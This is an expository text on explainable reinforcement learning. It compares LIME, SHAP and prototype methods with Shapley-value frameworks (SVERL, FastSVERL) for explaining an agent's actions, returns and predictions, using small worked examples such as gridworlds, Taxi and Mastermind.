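# Explaining Sequential Decision Policies with Local Surrogates and Prototypes

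## Policies, local surrogates and prototypes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Engineers have trained policies to play games, control robots and drive cars, and developers of language models use the same methods in the later stages of training. The policy is usually a neural network, which people can't read like a list of rules, so they need a separate method to explain why the agent acted as it did.

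The best-known explanation methods were developed for classifiers rather than sequential decision policies. A classifier takes one input, such as a photograph, and returns one label, such as the species of the bird in it. LIME and SHAP each explain a single output. LIME uses a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input, and SHAP can also use one. ProtoPNet is a classifier that decides by comparing the input with prototypes, which are real examples kept from its training data. Researchers have since applied LIME and SHAP to policies, and Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, includes such work in a review of more than 250 papers. The adaptation looks easy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the state takes the place of the input data and the action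 takes the place of the label.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action.

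Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

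Sutton and Barto leave the probabilities as symbols, but the definitions are easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a search on a high battery collects two cans on average and leaves the charge high with probability 0.75. With probability 0.7, a search on a low battery collects two cans and leaves the charge low. Otherwise the robot has to be rescued, and its charge is restored to high. Recharging earns nothing and always restores the charge to high.

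The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, say 0.9. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

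Take a cautious policy that searches when the charge is high and recharges when it is low. Its values satisfy two equations:

$$V(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[0.75\,V(\text{high}) + 0.25\,V(\text{low})], \qquad V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{high})$$

The solution gives a value of about 16.3 for the high state and 14.7 for the low state. Departing from this policy once to search on a low battery has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, compared with zero for recharging. But the Q-value of that search is only about 14.2, against 14.7 for recharging, so recharging is the better action despite its lower immediate reward.

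State occupancy is how often a policy visits each state when it runs. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it with the same discounting as the return:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. Compare the cautious robot with a reckless one that searches whatever its charge, both starting with a high battery:

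| | Recharges when low | Searches when low |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the high state | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| Value of the low state | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| Occupancy of the low state | 18% | 38% |

The two policies differ in one action in one state, but this difference doubles the share of time the robot spends on a low battery. A policy also determines which states are reachable, meaning that they can occur after the present one when the agent follows that policy. If the model had a separate state for a robot stranded with a flat battery, only the reckless robot could reach it.

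### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a black box, a model whose inner workings the user cannot read. It relies on the idea that a complicated function may look roughly like a straight line close to one point, even if no straight line describes it overall.

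1. Rewrite the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each marked 1 for "present". In a text the parts are words. In an image they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts switched to 0. A zero deletes the word or greys out the patch.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
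4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with at most $K$ parts allowed a nonzero weight. LIME picks the parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, "sneeze" and "headache" might have positive weights and "no fatigue" a negative one.

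Formally, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input, $g$ a candidate surrogate from a family $G$, and $k_x$ the closeness weight. LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} k_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad k_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z'$ is the list of zeros and ones for an altered copy and $z$ is the same copy turned back into a real text or image. The sum penalises infidelity, that is, disagreement between surrogate and model near $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, here by ruling out any surrogate with more than $K$ nonzero weights. $D$ is a distance, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, which amounts to deciding what "near" means.

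This can catch problems that accuracy alone does not reveal. In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

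Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two ways the method can fail. First, the parts may not capture the real reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the label. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear surrogate will fit it well. A user can at least detect a poor fit by measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the sampled copies.

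Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, split the local surrogate method into separate modules for the representation, the sampling and the surrogate, and showed that each can be replaced. Their remarks on tabular data matter most for policies, since many agents observe lists of sensor readings rather than images. LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges, such as "$x_1$ lies between 2 and 7". To query the model, it must turn each range back into a number, which it draws at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Because LIME fits its surrogate to probabilities, the surrogate also covers only one class at a time, which the user selects.

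### SHAP

LIME's closeness weights are a heuristic. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with a rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP the members are the features and the winnings are the model's output. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features:

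$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random ordering of all the features.

Suppose a model gives a patient with a sneeze and a headache a 0.9 probability of flu. Its expected output is 0.2 with neither symptom known, 0.6 with only the sneeze known, and 0.3 with only the headache known. The sneeze adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The headache adds 0.3 if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes first, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between the model's output of 0.9 and the starting point of 0.2.

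Lundberg and Lee call that last property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get no credit, and that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties among explanations that add up one number per feature. The proof takes $v$ as given, but most of the practical difficulty is in $v$.

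The trouble is that a trained model wants a complete input. One cannot simply leave a feature out. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that share the known features:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Estimating this exactly is hard, so the usual shortcut is to treat the features as independent. According to the SHAP software's documentation, the user supplies a background dataset, and the program fills in each hidden feature with the values it takes in that dataset. When features are correlated, the filled-in inputs can be combinations that never occur, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model behaves on those inputs.

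The number of subsets is a further obstacle, since $M$ features have $2^M$ of them. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, just as LIME does. The difference is the weight of a sample with $|z'|$ features present:

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

With this weight and no complexity penalty, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. Samples with almost all or almost none of the features present get the most weight, because they come closest to isolating a single feature's effect. LIME instead gives more weight to samples close to the full input.

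### ProtoPNet

LIME and SHAP explain models that are already trained. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead builds a network whose own computation is meant to serve as the explanation, and tests it on photographs of 200 bird species.

An encoder, the convolutional part of an ordinary image network, first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, a latent vector, that describes one region of the image. The network also stores a set of prototypes, ten for each species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a cell's. For every prototype $p_j$ the network finds the most similar cell $z$ and computes a score:

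$$s_j = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The score is large when some region of the photograph lies close to the prototype, and it falls toward zero as the distance grows. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps it finite when the match is perfect. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, and these totals are then converted to probabilities. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototype head of that species and the wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing. A user can check the decision one score at a time, with a picture for each score.

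Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the loss has one term that pulls at least one region of each image toward a prototype of the image's species, and another that pushes the image's regions away from prototypes of other species. During this stage, the final-layer weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species.

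The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from a real training image of the same species. Until then, a prototype is a point in the encoder's space that need not correspond to anything a person could look at. After projection, the network can display the prototype as a piece of a photograph. Moving the prototypes changes the model and could make its predictions worse. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the predicted species led by a large enough margin before projection.

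In the last stage, only the final weights are trained, while the encoder and prototypes stay fixed. A penalty drives the negative weights toward zero to discourage weak explanations based on what an input does not resemble, such as "it is a woodpecker because it does not look like a gull".

ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same encoders without a prototype layer (78.0% against 81.5% with ResNet-152), and it was slightly more accurate with two older encoders. These figures come from a task with fixed labels and a fixed collection of images. The guarantee about projection also applies only to single predictions and does not cover what a changed prediction might lead to.

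### What a classifier gives for free

A classifier supplies these methods with three things that a policy does not.

An image classifier's labels do not affect which images it receives next, so one fixed collection of images can serve for training, background data and prototypes. A policy's actions, however, help determine which states come next. For example, the robot's time on a low battery rose from 18% to 38% after one change in its behavior. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this dependence of states on actions violates the assumption, common to most statistical learning, that examples are independent draws from one distribution.

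A classifier's label for a bird is the whole decision to be explained, whereas a policy's action is one step in a longer course of behaviour. The action's merit can lie entirely in what it makes possible later, as with recharging.

When an agent, or a surrogate acting in its place, takes a wrong action, it can end up in states unlike any in its data, where further mistakes are more likely. This is called compounding error. It does not affect an image classifier, because mistaking a gull for a tern in one photograph does not make the next photograph harder to classify.

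*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), an overview presented at that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), mainly addresses the second of these gaps. It defines sequential decision-making as a series of related decisions over time in pursuit of a goal, where each decision may depend on earlier decisions, current observations or projected future states. Feature attribution, the family of methods that includes LIME and SHAP, may reveal which features influenced a policy network's choice of action. It does not explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

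They offer this as an argument and report no experiment, but the example of the can-collecting robot supports it. If a user asks why the robot recharged, an attribution method will attribute the decision to the low battery. That is correct, but the method can report nothing else, since the charge is the only feature. The actual reason to recharge is the comparison between 14.7 and 14.2, and the policy outputs neither number. A user who knew the immediate rewards and saw only the attribution could reasonably conclude that the robot had made a mistake.

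Feature attribution can still be useful for policies. A faithful account of which sensor reading drove an action could expose an agent that relies on an irrelevant cue, much as LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier. Milani and colleagues put such explanations, which cover the immediate context of single actions, in a separate category from explanations of long-term behaviour. Baier and colleagues widen the list of things one might want to explain to include whole sequences of decisions, the algorithm that produced them and the environment in which the agent acts. LIME and SHAP can be applied more broadly than they usually are, because both need only a function that returns a number. That number can be the probability of an action or, as in later work on Shapley values for returns, the reward the agent goes on to collect.

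## Deciding what to explain: the action, the return or the prediction

A classifier has one output to explain, but an agent in a given state has at least three quantities to explain: the probability of its next action, the return it goes on to earn, and the return someone predicts for it. The same feature can have a high importance score for one and a score of zero for another.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework to distinguish these numbers. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extended it and named the three targets behaviour, outcome and prediction. Behaviour is the choice of an action. An outcome is a consequence of acting, which in SVERL means the expected return. A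 prediction is an estimate of that return, which can come from the agent's own value network or an outside observer.

Earlier applications of SHAP rarely drew these distinctions. Some researchers applied it to the value functions of agents that managed power-grid emergencies or traffic lights. Others applied it to the policies of agents that planned drone paths, docked automatically or controlled production. In their 2025 review of this work, Beechey and colleagues argue that an explanation of a value function explains a prediction, and that users are wrong to read it as a reason for the agent's actions. They also find a technical fault in some of the policy studies. SHAP averages a model's outputs, which works for action probabilities but is meaningless for action labels. If 1 stands for left, 2 for straight on and 3 for right, the average of left and right is straight on.

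### Three characteristic functions

Game theorists call $v$, the part of the Shapley formula that gives a number for each subset of features, the characteristic function. Let $s$ be the state to explain, $C$ the set of features left visible, and $s_C$ their values in $s$. For behaviour, SVERL uses

$$v_{\text{beh}}(C) = \sum_{s'} d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the share of time the agent spends in $s'$, counting only the states that match $s$ on the visible features. SVERL counts visits without discounting. When some features are hidden, several states are possible, and the formula averages the policy over them. This is SHAP's conditional expectation with the agent's state occupancy in place of a dataset. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a pendulum, the policy's mean action replaces the action probability.

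For prediction, the same average runs over estimated returns $\hat V$:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \sum_{s'} d^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat V(s')$$

The outcome function has a different form:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid s_t = s\bigr]$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the averaged action probabilities in state $s$ and the original policy $\pi$ everywhere else. So $v_{\text{pred}}$ averages the returns the agent receives with all its features visible, while $v_{\text{out}}$ measures the return it receives when it acts on less information in $s$.

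Beechey and colleagues prove that, for each target, only Shapley values satisfy four fairness axioms. Like the proof for SHAP, these proofs take $v$ as given, so they give no reason to prefer one target to another.

### What a value function can and cannot explain

Gridworld-A, an example from the 2023 paper, is small enough to work out in full. It has two columns and three rows. The agent starts in either bottom square with equal probability, and both top squares are goals. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal adds 10, without discounting. North is the best move everywhere. The expected return is 8 from the bottom squares (states 1 and 2) and 9 from the middle squares (states 3 and 4). The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$.

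Each episode passes through one bottom square and one middle square, so the agent spends a quarter of its time in each of the four. For state 1 this gives:

| Visible features | Matching states | Predicted return | Return actually earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| $x$ only | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| $y$ only | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Revealing $y$ lowers the predicted return by 0.5, whether or not $x$ is already visible. The Shapley values are therefore −0.5 for $y$ and zero for $x$. But the agent goes North in all four states, so the averaged policy also goes North, whichever coordinates are hidden. The agent earns 8 in every row, so neither coordinate contributes to its performance.

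The opposite mismatch occurs in Tic-Tac-Toe, where the agent plays a perfect opponent and receives a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An optimal agent always draws, so its value function is zero in every state. Beechey and colleagues examine a position in which the agent must block at once or lose. Shapley values of the value function are zero for all nine squares, including the two squares with the opponent's marks that make the block necessary. The outcome version gives those two squares the largest contributions, because an agent that cannot see them may fail to block.

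The −0.5 in Gridworld-A is still correct as an explanation of the prediction. A low $y$ means that the goal is further away, so an observer who learns that $y$ is low should predict a lower return. Explanations of the prediction can also agree with good decisions. The 2025 paper describes a game in which an agent may re-roll either of two dice, both or neither. After each choice, the game ends with probability 0.5, with a reward of 1 if the dice total at least 10. The optimal policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6 on the table, the 3 contributes −0.22 to the predicted return and the 6 contributes +0.23. Across all 36 states, a die's contribution is negative exactly when the policy re-rolls it. This match need not hold in other games, as Tic-Tac-Toe shows.

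### A feature can drive the action and leave the return unchanged

Suppose a self-driving car follows road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and reads 10 miles. The car turns right, although a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally short route. At the second junction, the sign points left and reads 2 miles. The car turns left and arrives, whereas a right turn would have taken it off the map. Each turn gives a reward of -1, and arrival gives a reward of 10.

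Beechey and colleagues compute Shapley values for all three targets. Arrow and distance always receive equal values here, because either one is enough to tell the two junctions apart, so the table shows one number for both:

| Junction | Behaviour (turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second: left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

With neither feature visible, the averaged policy makes the correct turn half the time. Seeing either feature raises that probability to 1, so the two share the gain of 0.5. At the first junction, the choice of turn doesn't affect the return, which is 8 either way. At the second, choosing without either feature earns 9 half the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 4. Seeing both features raises the average to 9, and each feature gets half the difference, or 2.5. The prediction column only shows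 that the car is further from its destination at the first junction than at the second.

A user who looked only at the behaviour column would conclude that the two signs matter equally, so a highway authority deciding which sign to maintain needs the outcome column.

Behaviour explanations also leave out a feature's effect on other actions, because each covers the probability of a single action. In one state of Gridworld-C, another small grid from the 2023 paper, the $x$ coordinate contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best move. But both contribute equally to the return, because $x$ also raises the probability of the worst move.

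The same feature can contribute positively to one target and negatively to another, as a two-letter version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows. The agent has guessed AA, and the clue is that one letter is in the right place, so the code is AB or BA. Beechey and colleagues find that this clue contributes strongly to the agent's next guess and to its return. Its contribution to the predicted return is strongly negative, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only BB.

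### Measuring a feature's contribution to the return

The 2023 paper calls the outcome version SVERL-P, where P stands for performance. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the state $s$ to explain and a subset $C$ of features to leave visible.
2. Find the states that the agent visits and that match $s$ on those features, and record how often it visits each.
3. Average the policy's action probabilities over these states, weighted by the visits. If an action is unavailable in $s$, set its probability to zero and rescale the rest.
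4. Start the agent in $s$. Whenever it is in $s$, draw its action from the averaged probabilities. In every other state, use the original policy.
5. Record the expected return, for example by averaging many runs.
6. Repeat for every subset and put the results into the Shapley formula.

Since the agent behaves normally outside $s$, any change in the return must come from the information hidden from the agent in $s$. The averaging in step 3 is justified because, of all policies that use only the features in $C$, the averaged one has the smallest mean squared difference from the original action probabilities.

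The arithmetic is easy to follow in Gridworld-B, which has two columns and four rows, with the goals in the top row and the square above the bottom-left corner missing. An agent that starts in the bottom-left square (state 1) must go East to the bottom-right square (state 2) and then North three times, while one that starts in state 2 only has to go North. Half of all episodes include state 1, and every episode includes state 2 and the two squares above it, so the agent spends one seventh of its time in state 1 and two sevenths in each of the other three.

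With both coordinates hidden in state 1, the averaged policy goes East with probability 1/7 and North with probability 6/7. The missing square blocks the way north, so each attempt costs 1 and gets the agent nowhere. It needs seven moves on average to leave, and its return drops from 6 to 0. The expected returns for each subset, from the 2025 paper, lead to these contributions:

| State | None visible | $x$ only | $y$ only | Both | Contribution of $x$ | Contribution of $y$ |
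|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

In state 1, $x$ contributes twice as much as $y$, because the agent never visits any other square in the left column, so $x$ alone identifies the state. In state 2, $y$ contributes negatively. An agent that knows only that it is in the bottom row might be in state 1, so it goes East with probability 1/3 instead of 1/7 and wastes moves running into the edge.

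These explanations are local because they hide features in only one state. Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, in which the agent follows the averaged policy in every state. They compute Shapley values from each starting state and average them, weighted by state occupancy. For Gridworld-B they report 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. Applying their definition by hand to the grid described above gives about 0.86 and 0.36, and swapping the occupancies of states 1 and 2 gives the published figures. In both cases, $x$ matters more than twice as much as $y$.

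A local explanation can help someone investigate one decision, while a global one suits a designer who wants to know which sensor readings an agent relies on most over a whole drive. For instance, road markings might contribute a little in thousands of states, while the sight of an approaching ambulance might contribute a great deal in a few.

### Reading negative contributions

In the Taxi game, an agent drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them. It observes four features: its own $x$ and $y$ coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, a successful delivery adds 20, and an attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place subtracts a further 10. In one state that Beechey and colleagues analyse, the passenger is still waiting at one corner to be taken to another. The passenger's location contributes a great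 deal to the return, but the destination contributes negatively.

This result arises because the Shapley value averages over all subsets of features, including those in which the destination is visible and the passenger's location is hidden. In those cases the passenger might already be in the taxi, so the averaged policy is more likely to drive to the destination, which is a mistake here. It doesn't follow that the agent would do better without knowing the destination. The real agent observes both features, and since the passenger is still waiting, the destination shouldn't affect its route until after the pick-up.

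The Taxi example also contained a mistake. The 2023 paper reported that $y$ contributed much more than $x$, and explained that an agent without $y$ might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong square. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and that $x$ contributes more in this state. They say their original discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the feature subsets. The method's inventors had found a convincing explanation for numbers attached to the wrong features, so ordinary users are likely to do the same.

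The researchers were more careful with Minesweeper. In a four-by-four game with two mines, the outcome explanation gave negative values to unopened squares that hid mines. They guessed that this was because seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. To test this, they computed behaviour explanations for opening each square, and found that unopened squares did contribute positively to their own chance of being opened. The outcome values showed how much each square contributed, but testing the reason required explaining the agent's actions too.

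### From single states to patterns of behaviour

Beechey and colleagues prove that an agent's Shapley values for behaviour and prediction always average to zero over the states it visits, if each state is weighted by its occupancy. This average therefore can't serve as an overview of the agent. The values cancel because they measure departures from a baseline that is itself the average over the same states. In Gridworld-A, for example, $y$ has a prediction value of −0.5 in the two bottom squares and +0.5 in the two middle ones. Outcome values need not cancel, but Beechey and colleagues leave open what their average means.

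Other questions about an agent go beyond a single state. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted the methods by what they explain. It counted 105 papers on single actions and 192 on whole policies, but only 17 on the learning process, 11 on trajectories (including which time steps were critical) and 3 on the agent's objectives. None of the methods lets a user ask about a specified pattern that recurs across episodes.

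Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender that answers 10% of all requests with the same song. Each recommendation may be reasonable, so explaining a single action doesn't reveal the pattern, while an explanation of the entire policy includes everything else the recommender does. They propose that the user write the pattern as a behaviour measure, a function that takes a policy and returns a number, such as the average probability of that song over a fixed set of requests. They suggest that SVERL-P could then explain this number instead of the return, but they have not implemented such a method.

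### The cost, and how FastSVERL reduces it

An exact SVERL explanation requires an average over the state space for each of the $2^{n}$ subsets of $n$ features. The small Minesweeper game has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation requires roughly 11 billion terms. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because each pair of a state and a subset defines a new policy whose return must be estimated.

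*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced FastSVERL, which replaces these sums with up to three trained neural networks.

The first network learns the behaviour characteristic function. Its input is a state in which a special value covers the hidden features, and its target is the original policy's action probability in the complete state:

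$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s, C; \beta)\bigr|^2$$

The network cannot distinguish states that look the same after masking, so its best output is the average of their targets, which is the value SVERL requires. The agent itself never receives a masked input. A network for predictions works the same way, with estimated returns as targets.

To explain outcomes, FastSVERL trains a value network for a single conditioned policy, which takes two extra inputs, the state to explain and the set of visible features. In that state, the agent uses the averaged probabilities from the behaviour network, and in all others it follows the original policy. The value network can then estimate the return for every combination of state and feature subset, so the user does not have to solve a separate problem for each.

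A last network outputs the Shapley values of all features at once. Its training follows FastSHAP, an earlier method for classifiers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Bigr|^2$$

The subsets $C$ are sampled in proportion to the Kernel SHAP weights. After training, a correction divides any remaining error equally among the features so that the values add up to the right total.

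Beechey and Şimşek first tested FastSVERL on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute exact answers. The networks for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome Shapley values all reached a mean squared error below 0.01. Errors accumulated from one network to the next, so a network trained on another network's approximate output was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

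They then moved to versions too large for exact computation. For behaviour explanations, the average number of training updates before convergence was as follows:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates, characteristic network | Updates, Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

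The number of states rises more than 6,000-fold from top to bottom, yet the amount of training needed hardly changes. But in a separate test on grids, some with many dimensions, it grew roughly as a power of the number of states and barely depended on the number of features. The results probably differ because a trained Mastermind agent visits only a tiny part of its state space.

In the large games, the Shapley network's low loss is weaker evidence than measured accuracy, because it means only that the network reproduces the characteristic network's approximations, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek examined only one position in the largest game. The explanation there was sensible, since the agent's three most recent guesses had the most influence, while the redundant first guess and the empty rows had almost none. The evidence is weaker for outcomes, because they can prove that the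 ideal behaviour and prediction networks recover the exact values but have no such proof for the outcome network, which depends on deep reinforcement learning. The final loss of the outcome Shapley network also rose with the size of the game, from 0.16 to 0.76.

A faster variant of FastSVERL draws one random state that matches the visible features and uses the policy's output there as a noisy target, instead of training a characteristic network. The noise averages out over many updates. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and matched the accuracy of training on exact characteristic values. It saved little time for outcome explanations, where the value network takes up most of the training time.

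The explanation networks can also train alongside an agent that is still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors jumped when the policy improved quickly, but they stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. When the agent cannot collect new experience, FastSVERL can reuse old data and reweight it towards the current policy, but in tests this gave less accurate results than fresh data.

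### What the averaged policy stands for

FastSVERL reduces the computation SVERL needs but keeps its central assumption. Behaviour and outcome explanations both still depend on the averaged policy, which nobody has trained and no agent follows. Beechey and colleagues reject the natural alternative of training a new agent without the hidden features, for two reasons. Training may fail to converge when the agent sees too little. A new agent also solves a new problem, so we may learn nothing about the original agent from its behaviour, especially if the original was suboptimal or did not learn from rewards. They also reject feeding the original agent a placeholder for "unknown", because it never learned what the placeholder means.

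The averaged policy also has a problem when features carry the same information. Two cars at the road signs above could drive identically even though one uses only the arrow and the other uses both the arrow and the distance. SVERL's average is then the same for both cars, and it gives the distance half the credit in each case. If we fill in the hidden feature independently of the visible one, as the SHAP software does, the distance correctly gets zero credit for the car that ignores it. But this requires running the policy on signs that don't exist, such as a left arrow with 10 miles, where its output may be meaningless.

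Research on imitation learning gives a way to judge how far the averaged policy is from what a trained agent would do. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to copy recorded state-action pairs. If the model sees only some of the features, the best it can do is average the original policy's actions over the states it cannot tell apart, which gives the same policy as SVERL's averaging. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this effect "policy averaging". In driving research, *IGDrivSim* (2024) states that such copying fails when the expert's policy is optimal given what the expert sees but not given what the imitator sees. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) adds that a fully informed expert never demonstrates exploration, so an imitator cannot learn from it how to look for the information it lacks.

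Gridworld-B shows how large the difference can be. When both coordinates are hidden in every state, the averaged policy goes North with probability 6/7 and East with probability 1/7 at each move. Its expected return is 6.5 from state 2 and −0.5 from state 1, or 3 on average. A blind agent that can count its moves does much better by going East once and then North three times. This route is optimal from state 1, and from state 2 it wastes only the first move before leading straight to the goal. The return is 6 from either start, compared with an average of 6.5 for an agent that sees everything. The coordinates are therefore worth 3.5 points when measured with the averaged policy, but only 0.5 when measured with an agent that can learn to do without them.

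Retraining can't simply replace averaging in local explanations, though. If the coordinates disappeared only in state 1, the agent could infer its location from their absence. A retrained agent would learn to go East whenever they were missing, so every feature's contribution would be zero.

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained agents to play Connect Four while randomly hiding the colours of some pieces. The agents learned a policy for incomplete boards, so nobody had to construct one afterwards. The approach does not work for an agent already trained in the ordinary way. Beechey and colleagues also point out that it limits how many features can be hidden at once, to keep training stable, whereas computing Shapley values requires every subset of features. If a feature has a close substitute, its importance may be apparent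 only when both are hidden.

The choice between averaging and retraining therefore depends on what someone needs to know. An investigator who wants to know what an existing agent relied on when it made a bad move can use the averaged policy, provided they state that assumption when they report the result. An engineer who wants to know whether the next version of a robot can do without a sensor should train a version without that sensor.

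## Fitting a local surrogate to one decision

SVERL compares each decision with an average over the states the agent visits. LIME does not need this average. The user makes many slightly altered copies of one state, records what the policy would do in each, and fits a linear model to the results. This takes much less computation, but the explanation depends on which altered states the user chose.

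The method works on any policy that picks from a list of actions or outputs a number. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives an example in which Gjærum and colleagues used LIME to explain an autonomous vessel's docking policy.

### The procedure and its choices

The steps are the same as for a classifier, with the state as the input. The environment doesn't have to run while the user queries the policy. The user has to choose the output $y$ to explain, the features the explanation will mention, the altered states, and the kernel width $\sigma$ in LIME's closeness weights. By default, the LIME software fits the linear model with a ridge penalty, which favours small coefficients.

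For an agent with a few discrete actions, the output $y$ is usually the probability of the action it took. The action itself is a poor target because it hides how close the decision was. Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that classifier probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label.

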